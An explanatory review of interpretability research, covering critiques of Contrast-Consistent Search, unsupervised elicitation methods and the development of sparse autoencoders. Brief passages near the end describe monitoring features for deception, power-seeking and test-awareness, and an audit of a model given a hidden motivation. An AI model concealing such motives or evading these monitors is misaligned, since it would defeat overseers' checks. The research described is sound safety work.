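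In May 2023 Scott Emmons argued that people were crediting the wrong part of the method, and that nearly all of its accuracy came from the contrast pairs rather than the CCS loss. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, reached 97% of CCS's accuracy when applied to the differences between the two activations in each pair. (With the slightly higher figures in the table above, PCA reaches 98%.) A related clustering method also reached 98%, and neither method uses the CCS loss. Emmons would have started any follow-up with PCA.

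Burns and his co-authors had reported this comparison themselves, and took it as a sign that truth is a prominent feature and easy to find. There is also a reason why the two methods agree. Let *s*<sup>+</sup> and *s*<sup>−</sup> be the positions of a pair's two activations along some direction. After normalisation both average zero, so the quantity that PCA maximises is

Var(*s*<sup>+</sup> − *s*<sup>−</sup>) = E[(*s*<sup>+</sup>)<sup>2</sup>] + E[(*s*<sup>−</sup>)<sup>2</sup>] − 2E[*s*<sup>+</sup>*s*<sup>−</sup>]

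where E stands for the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when the scores have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. Emmons, who credited this observation to Nora Belrose, concluded that PCA rewards much the same properties as CCS. So his finding doesn't show that consistency is useless, only that the new loss adds little to what a standard method already does with the same pairs.

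### Twenty directions

*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) examines how special the direction found by CCS is. Fabien Roger used only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. On some of the easy ones, probes with random, untrained directions averaged about 75%, partly because the sign is unresolved, so a probe that is usually wrong can count as one that is usually right. Roger concluded that the baseline to beat on such data is 75% rather than 50%.

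He then ran CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy declined only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, for example, removing the first direction lowered it from 92% to 91%. So there seemed to be at least 20 candidates for the model's "beliefs", and picking out the right one, as Burns planned to do, would take far more information than Burns had hoped. Roger also found that the loss on new examples was sometimes above 0.2, which is worse than the loss of a probe that always outputs 0.4. The probe often classified both answers as true or both as false, but still tended to score the right one higher.

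Burns replied in detail under the post. He accepted most of the results, including the better baseline. But he thought going from 75% to 95% was a large improvement, since it cuts the error rate to a fifth. He also doubted that 20 directions meant 20 different features. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters, many different planes will separate them and give the same answers.

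A toy case illustrates his point. If every true statement sits at the point (1, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1), the horizontal and vertical directions each sort the statements perfectly, even though they are at right angles. Roger had found something similar. When he removed the single direction from the average false statement to the average true one, accuracy fell to about 50% for both CCS and supervised probes. Burns took this as a sign that there was only one truth-like feature. He seems right that the 20 directions don't prove otherwise, but the experiment doesn't show that this feature represents what the model believes.

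### Bananas, sheds and Alice

The most damaging criticism came from Google. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a perfect CCS loss says nothing about truth. Take any yes-or-no property *h* of a question, with value 1 or 0, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let the probe output *p*<sup>+</sup> = *h* and *p*<sup>−</sup> = 1 − *h*. Then:

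- consistency loss = [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]<sup>2</sup> = [*h* − *h*]<sup>2</sup> = 0
- confidence loss = min(*h*, 1 − *h*)<sup>2</sup> = 0, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0

The probe's answer is the average of *h* and *h*, which is just *h*, the arbitrary property. A second theorem shows that for any CCS probe, perfect or not, and any set of answers, there is a probe with the same loss that gives those answers. This theorem uses a slightly corrected loss that treats 0 and 1 alike. The theorems don't show that a *linear* probe can express all these properties, or that training would find them. Whether CCS finds truth therefore depends on which features are easiest to find in the activations, and only experiments can show which those are.

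In the first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The unsupervised methods were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones on unmodified prompts, but their accuracy was 50% on the modified ones. PCA and another clustering method sorted the prompts by the added word, and so did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly.

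It isn't obvious how a linear probe could do this. The probe has to score "positive" high and "negative" low after one added word, and the reverse after the other. That requires the network to have a separate direction for the combination of the two words. When readers raised this problem, one of the authors replied that plots left out of the paper showed such directions.

The next experiment replaced "Banana", which nobody would add to a real dataset, with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated her opinion of the review, which was randomly chosen to be positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This fits Huben's worry about role-play, but Farquhar and colleagues mention a more mundane explanation, that the probe may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's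 opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

A third experiment avoids that problem because it never states Alice's opinion on the text being classified. She classifies texts by topic and gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes reproduced her wrong answers about companies while remaining accurate on other topics. They differed from the other CCS probes only in their random starting points. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave correct answers.

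Supervised probes worked well in all these experiments, so the right answers could be found. When the paper was announced, five of the paper's authors were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to help directly in carrying out an alignment strategy, and 70% confident of the same about unsupervised consistency methods in general. They also admitted that they had tried to show CCS reporting the mistaken beliefs that go with a political stance, but had got only inconsistent, inaccurate probes. Most of them were still 90 to 95% sure that CCS could pick up other people's beliefs, though their confidence rests more on argument than on this evidence. They said they would change their minds if someone showed, from a model's internal mechanisms, that it stores its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of characters it simulates.

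### Why CCS favours prominent features

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, identified the confidence loss as a likely cause. Burns and colleagues had added this loss to rule out the probe that always outputs 0.5. But when Schouten and Bloem trained probes on Amazon reviews without it, and ruled out that probe by other means, accuracy was 64% to 72%, compared with 93% for ordinary CCS. When they removed the consistency loss instead, accuracy was 94%.

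Their explanation is that along a direction where activations hardly vary, every probability is close to 0.5, so the probe is trivially consistent. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions where activations vary a lot. This helps when truth is the most prominent difference within the pairs, and it would explain why PCA does nearly as well and why the probe can track the banana instead of truth.

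They propose looking for *relative* consistency instead. The two activations in a pair should have a small sum compared with how much they vary separately. This is an eigenproblem, which linear algebra can solve exactly, so the result doesn't depend on a random starting point. On one entailment dataset, CCS scored anywhere from 49% to 90% depending on the starting point, while one version of the new method scored 82%. It matches CCS where CCS is reliable and falls within CCS's range elsewhere.

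The solution is also a ranked list of directions, with a number for how strongly the pairs contrast along each. If one number stands out, the dataset has isolated a single feature. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, two numbers stood out. The top direction tracked whether an answer was pleasant, separating "His guests went hungry" from "His guests were gracious". The second predicted the right answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best CCS probe. A researcher can therefore see that the pairs also contrast along a feature other than truth, but must still judge which direction is which.

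### Elicitation without probes

Burns's larger hope did better than his method. He and Roger were among the co-authors when Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). ICM doesn't look at activations. It searches for a set of true-or-false labels that the model finds mutually predictable, and then trains the model on them. The score of a set of labels is

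*U* = α × (sum of log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts with about eight random labels. It then labels one example at a time, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score improves. Early on, it sometimes keeps a worse score so as not to get stuck.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, ICM reached 90.9% accuracy, close to the 92.0% from training on correct labels. CCS reached 63.0%, even though the researchers chose its best layer and better sign. The gap was smaller in checking solutions to school mathematics problems, where ICM scored 77.0% and CCS 67.0%. In judging which of two replies is more helpful and harmless, ICM scored 68.0%, above the 65.5% from training on human labels, while CCS scored 53.0%, barely better than guessing.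 The comparison isn't quite even, because ICM retrains the whole model while CCS fits only one direction.

ICM also worked on a task that people do badly. Given one blog post by a man and one by a woman, it identified the man's about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for human judges. But it failed completely when the researchers defined good poems as those that mention the sun, since no model could infer that preference. As with CCS, logical consistency was the less important part of the method, and removing it from the TruthfulQA experiment made results only moderately worse. ICM also relies on the model's predictions of text, which Burns had avoided in 2022 because they reflect what humans would say. Its high scores don't resolve that concern, because humans supplied the correct answers on these benchmarks.

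Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), again including Roger, argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that such benchmarks are too easy. They tested CCS, PCA, a method related to ICM that needs less compute, and several others on harder data, and none was reliable. Adding a character who agrees with a randomly chosen solution to a mathematics problem lowered most methods' scores by over ten percentage points. When the prompt asked whether political statements were accurate, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

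Unbalanced data also caused problems. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) had already noted that all the original CCS experiments used equal numbers of each answer, which requires knowing the answers. Canavan and colleagues tried to detect malicious computer commands after training on examples that were at least 99% safe. No unsupervised method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time. A probe trained with labels on a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, scored 87% on the larger of two models but only 67% on the smaller. However, CCS did at least as well as usual when every mathematics solution in its training data was wrong.

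The last test mixed mathematics with political value judgements, which have no agreed truth value. The methods' predictions were nearly as confident on the politics as on the mathematics. Combining several probes, or adding labelled easy examples, only partly helped. Canavan and colleagues worry most that the methods could fail without anyone noticing. People would want to use them on questions they can't answer themselves, such as whether an AI system is breaking the law in ways no human would notice, and nothing in a probe's output would show that it had found the wrong feature.

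## Sparse autoencoders: separating overlapping features

CCS looks for a single property the researcher chose in advance. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge wanted to find all the features in a layer, including ones nobody had thought to look for. They couldn't treat each neuron as one feature, because many neurons are polysemantic. Standard methods such as PCA couldn't find all the features either, because they find at most as many directions as the space has dimensions, and superposition lets a network represent more features than that.

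The three researchers borrowed their approach from *sparse coding*. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a program can learn a set of small patterns such that any patch of a natural photograph is roughly the sum of a few of them. The learned patterns resembled the edges that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Such a set is called a *dictionary*, and it can have more entries than a patch has pixels. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites sparse sentence representations from 2018 as a precedent in language. Anthropic's September 2022 study of small networks, "Toy Models of Superposition", directly prompted the three researchers' work.

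### Why sparsity helps

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and three features, which point 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activation (1, 0) could be one unit of the first feature, or two units of the first and one of each of the others, because the second and third together cancel one unit of the first. Infinitely many combinations fit, so the activation alone doesn't determine which features were active. But if few features are active at once, the first combination is the likely one. It also has the smallest total, 1 instead of 4, so a method that penalises the total favours it.

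In practice the researcher doesn't know the directions either, and has to work them out from many activations. An *autoencoder*, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, can do both jobs at once. The three researchers, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, described theirs in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Their autoencoder takes an activation **x** and computes

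**c** = ReLU(*W* **x** + **b**)

**x̂** = *D* **c**

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list **c** has one coefficient for each dictionary element, and the columns of *D* are the elements' directions. Training adjusts *W*, **b** and *D* to minimise

*L* = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖<sup>2</sup> + α(*c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> + … )

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which pushes most coefficients to zero, and α sets its strength. Every column of *D* must have length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the coefficients tiny and the columns long.

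### Recovering features that the researchers had planted

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the team first made artificial activations from known features. These features were 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, and each activation combined about five of them on average. To make the data more realistic, the team made some features more common than others and made some tend to occur together.

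The team scored each dictionary by its *mean max cosine similarity* (MMCS) with the true features:

MMCS = (1/*h*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> max<sub>*j*</sub> cos(**f**<sub>*i*</sub>, **d**<sub>*j*</sub>)

Here **f**<sub>*i*</sub> is one of the *h* true features, **d**<sub>*j*</sub> is a dictionary element, and the cosine is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The formula takes the cosine between each true feature and its closest dictionary element, then averages these values. If the true features are horizontal and vertical, and the dictionary has a horizontal element and a diagonal one, the best matches are 1 and 0.71 and the MMCS is 0.85. A perfect dictionary scores 1, and one made of 512 random directions in this space would score about 0.2.

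The autoencoder recovered the true features almost completely when α was between about 0.03 and 0.3. It also worked with dictionaries from one to eight times the true size, although the score fell slowly as they grew. This success surprised the researchers, who had thought the autoencoder might reconstruct the activations well from the wrong directions. It did so when the penalty was too weak, so low reconstruction error alone doesn't show that a dictionary is correct.

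### Choosing the settings when nobody knows the answer

With a real model, the researchers had no true features to compare against, so they tried three other ways to choose the penalty and the dictionary size.

They began by counting dead elements, which are dictionary elements that never activate. Every element is useful while the dictionary is smaller than the number of features, but once it is larger, some are unnecessary and go dead. On the artificial data, the largest dictionary without dead elements had the right size when they used the strongest penalty that didn't cause any.

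They also looked for "loss stickiness". As α rises, the reconstruction error stays nearly flat for a while and then jumps. The L1 term also has a flat stretch, and the autoencoder had found the true features where the two stretches overlapped. This was more helpful for choosing the penalty than the dictionary size.

Finally, they compared dictionaries with each other. Two dictionaries that have both found the true features should agree, whereas wrong dictionaries can differ in many ways, so the MMCS between a dictionary and larger ones should peak at the right size. But agreement was also high for some dictionaries half the true size. Perhaps these had learned the most common features first, which would make them agree with larger dictionaries even though they missed half the features.

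The three methods were meant to check one another, but they disagreed when the team then applied them to a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. The team trained autoencoders on the model's MLP activations. No elements died, even in the largest dictionaries, which suggested that there were more than 100,000 features. The loss dropped sharply at about 1,000 elements and flattened around 32,000, without the peaks seen in the artificial data. Dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different features.

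The researchers said to take the figure of 100,000 with "a very heavy pinch of salt". If it was right, extracting a large model's features might take more compute than training the model. The researchers were increasingly attracted to building models without superposition instead.

### The 2023 update and the replications

In early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge reported in *Minor sparse coding update* on a very small model with a 16-dimensional residual stream and 64 neurons in each MLP layer. They also made the artificial data harder, with eight times as many features as dimensions. This time the two sets of plots looked much more alike. They suspected the earlier plots had differed because they had severely undertrained the autoencoders.

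The new estimate was 512 to 1,024 features in one layer, of which about 600 were easy to label. That is 32 to 64 features per dimension of the residual stream, compared with almost 400 in the earlier report, though the models differ too much for a direct comparison. One element responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", another to Greek letters, and another to the 9 in dates like 1950. But in a random sample of 31 elements, the researchers marked six as polysemantic or possibly so, and one of the others responded to both "parking" and "Im". Their list of next steps included automated causal scrubbing with features in place of neurons.

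Conjecture's code was proprietary, so other researchers rewrote it. By June 2023, a group that included Hoagy Cunningham had reproduced the artificial-data results and released its code. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai had also reproduced them. The replications confirmed the report's strongest result, that the method recovers features planted in artificial data.

### Sharkey's retrospective and the trouble with L1

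About a year after publication, Sharkey reviewed the work in a comment under Conjecture's report. He guessed that the work had sped up this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months, "which feels like a win", and saw that as support for publishing quick, unpolished results. He regretted giving the figure of 100,000 features, because many people had read too much into it despite the caveats.

He also called his choice to divide the L1 penalty by the number of dictionary elements "pretty silly". Doubling the dictionary halved the penalty on the same set of coefficients, so α had to double to compensate. The original report had described the need for larger values of α with larger dictionaries as a complication, but this division probably caused much of it.

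A deeper problem is that the L1 penalty makes the coefficients too small. A reader supplied a simple example. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature whose true value is 2, and it must choose an estimate *x* to minimise

(2 − *x*)<sup>2</sup> + *x*

The slope of this expression is −2(2 − *x*) + 1, which is zero at *x* = 1.5. The loss there is 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, whereas the true value, 2, gives a loss of 2. In general, if the true value is *a* and the penalty has strength α, the best estimate is *a* − α/2, or zero if that is negative. The penalty therefore makes the estimates of strong features too low and removes sufficiently weak features entirely.

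Lamsiyah and colleagues describe several later designs that separate which features are active from how active they are. Gated autoencoders compute the two separately, JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each feature, and TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number *K* of coefficients for each input. As with earlier designs, TopK still requires finding the right setting, in this case *K*. In one experiment with 128 planted features, TopK recovered 98.4% of them when *K* was 20 but only 23.4% when it was 50.

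Sparsity can also favour the wrong features. Suppose the features "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" are at right angles, and the second never occurs without the first. If each has strength 1, representing "short" with two elements gives an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single element pointing halfway between them rebuilds the same activation with a penalty of only √2, or about 1.41. The autoencoder then has an element for "starts with S" that stays inactive on "short". Researchers call this *absorption*, and because of it, an inactive element doesn't show that the model lacks the information. Sharkey had a related worry, that the features were too fine-grained and might not be the ones the network itself uses. He added that a list of features does not explain how they interact, so finding the features does not identify the circuits they form.

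### From a six-layer model to Claude

Two projects applied the method to language models in 2023. Sharkey supervised the first, whose lead authors were Cunningham and Robert Huben, the critic of CCS. Their paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), first released in September 2023, compared dictionary elements with neurons and with directions found by other methods. They used automated scoring, in which a language model writes an explanation of a feature and then uses it to predict when the feature will be active. The dictionary elements scored higher on average. They also let the researchers pinpoint the features involved in a chosen task more precisely than other methods did.

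The second project was Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity", published the following month. It studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Anthropic trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 elements on activations from 8 billion data points, a far larger scale than Conjecture had managed. The interim report had called for a larger dictionary and far more data.

The report's influence on Anthropic is less clear. Sharkey described the two 2023 projects as parallel works that used his team's method or a slight modification of it. Anthropic's paper described the earlier reports as independent investigations prompted by its own work on superposition. The two accounts are compatible. Bricken, later the first author of the Anthropic paper, had commented on a draft of the interim report, which cited his 2022 finding that a different kind of autoencoder learns sparse features.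 So the influence ran in both directions. Anthropic would probably have arrived at sparse autoencoders soon anyway, as Sharkey's own estimate of a few months at most also suggests.

In May 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. Feedbagel's summary, *Anthropic researchers extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet using sparse autoencoders* (2026), reports that the largest dictionary had 34 million features. Some responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, and others to deception, bias or the pursuit of power. Changing a feature's strength could steer the model's behaviour. A forum post, *EIS XIII*, accused Anthropic of overselling the results in the name of safety and of ignoring earlier research on how apparently meaningful features can be illusions.

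### How much of the model do the features capture?

Researchers can test a dictionary by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring how well the model still predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually reduced a language model's performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. To study circuits, researchers would have to insert several autoencoders at once, which could reduce performance further.

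Papers had made this damage easy to miss by reporting loss recovered, which uses a model whose activations are set to zero as the baseline. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3, the model with the autoencoder 3.4, and the zeroed model 11. Loss recovered is then (11 − 3.4) / (11 − 3) = 95%, even though a rise from 3 to 3.4 is a serious drop in ability. Leo Gao, who worked on TopK autoencoders at OpenAI, agreed that the measure is misleadingly high. Nanda also agreed about the damage, but guessed that the autoencoders could still be useful.

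In January 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* raised a more basic doubt. It compared autoencoders trained on ordinary transformers with others trained on transformers whose parameters were still random, and found broadly similar quality scores across model sizes and layers. A random transformer has learned nothing about language, so high scores can't by themselves show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. One plausible reason for the similar scores is that even a random network gives each word its own pattern of activations. A dictionary element that responds only to the word "parking" would look interpretable, but it would reflect the text rather than any computation. The result casts more doubt on the scores than on the features, so a researcher defending a particular feature needs a test that a random network would fail.

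Changing a feature and watching the output is one such test, but it has a trap of its own. If a researcher changes the coefficients from **c** to **c**′ and feeds the model the new reconstruction *D* **c**′, the output may change because of the edit or because the reconstruction was poor to begin with. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference to the original activation:

**x**′ = **x** + *D*(**c**′ − **c**)

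This keeps whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. Even then, a successful edit shows only that the direction can influence the output, not that the model normally uses it, because an edit can work by activating a pathway that is usually inactive.

### Weak results on practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Its 2025 report, listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, was titled "Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research". In his later talk, Nanda said that he had learned little in the first half of 2024, when the team was trying to improve technical scores, and that the team learned more once it asked what the autoencoders were good for. He called them "actually pretty great" at suggesting unexpected explanations, but said simpler methods worked better when the researchers already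 knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

Later comparisons had similar results. In one benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues reanalysed, the task was to make a Llama model answer in a chosen language. Researchers took the average activation for that language, subtracted the average for others, and added the difference to the model's activations. This method scored 84.5 with ordinary activations and 42.3 with autoencoder features, but the two versions used different layers, which may explain part of the gap. Some studies had found that autoencoder features did better than ordinary activations in text classification, but the advantage shrank when researchers used an equally good method of combining information across tokens for the ordinary activations.

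An autoencoder uses its capacity to build a general inventory of whatever occurs in the training text, and it discards part of the activation. A probe or steering vector is built for one purpose and can use the whole activation. The inventory is worth these drawbacks when the researcher doesn't know what to look for, which was the reason for wanting one in 2022.

### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

Anthropic still uses them in this exploratory way. Its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* called them "a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors". Researchers typically start from a transcript in which a model did something worrying, see which features were active, and investigate the important ones. A feature might represent distress, for example, or awareness of being tested. Researchers can then use that feature as a probe to monitor other transcripts.

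The number of feature activations is a problem because an autoencoder gives a separate set of features for every token. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of activations, and many concern only grammar or particular words. Anthropic therefore tried averaging the model's activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. In one example, a model wrongly claimed that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The strongest features of an ordinary autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the new one concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. When a Claude model judged which set of features described a turn more completely, it chose the new autoencoder's 77% of the time. But the new features were worse for picking out the right turn from ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for the ordinary ones,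 because averaging obscures the specific words.

A month earlier, Anthropic had introduced a more radical alternative, an autoencoder without a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. The text replaces the coefficients, so researchers don't have to interpret individual dictionary elements.

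Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a model that researchers had given a hidden motivation. Automated investigators without access to the model's training data found the motivation 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool, and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. The tool clearly helped, but at least 85% of attempts still failed. The descriptions it produces also sometimes include invented details. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, just as it didn't guarantee the right dictionary in 2022. Each description also takes hundreds of tokens to write, so reading every token of a long transcript this way would take too much compute.

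Researchers now have other tools for the same work. In October, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presented an improved version of its Jacobian lens, which uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts in a model's middle layers. By December, when Lindsey announced the team's new priorities, the team was no longer focused mainly on splitting models into interpretable components.

Goodfire's change of direction is more striking because it concerns the reason for using sparse autoencoders at all. Its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* called them the most successful tools of their kind so far and cited the 2022 interim report first. Goodfire researcher Cammarata now argues that there are few overlapping features to separate. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, he counted each neuron's positive and negative responses separately and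 estimated that about 90% had one main job. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and warns that the exact percentages depend on what counts as one job.
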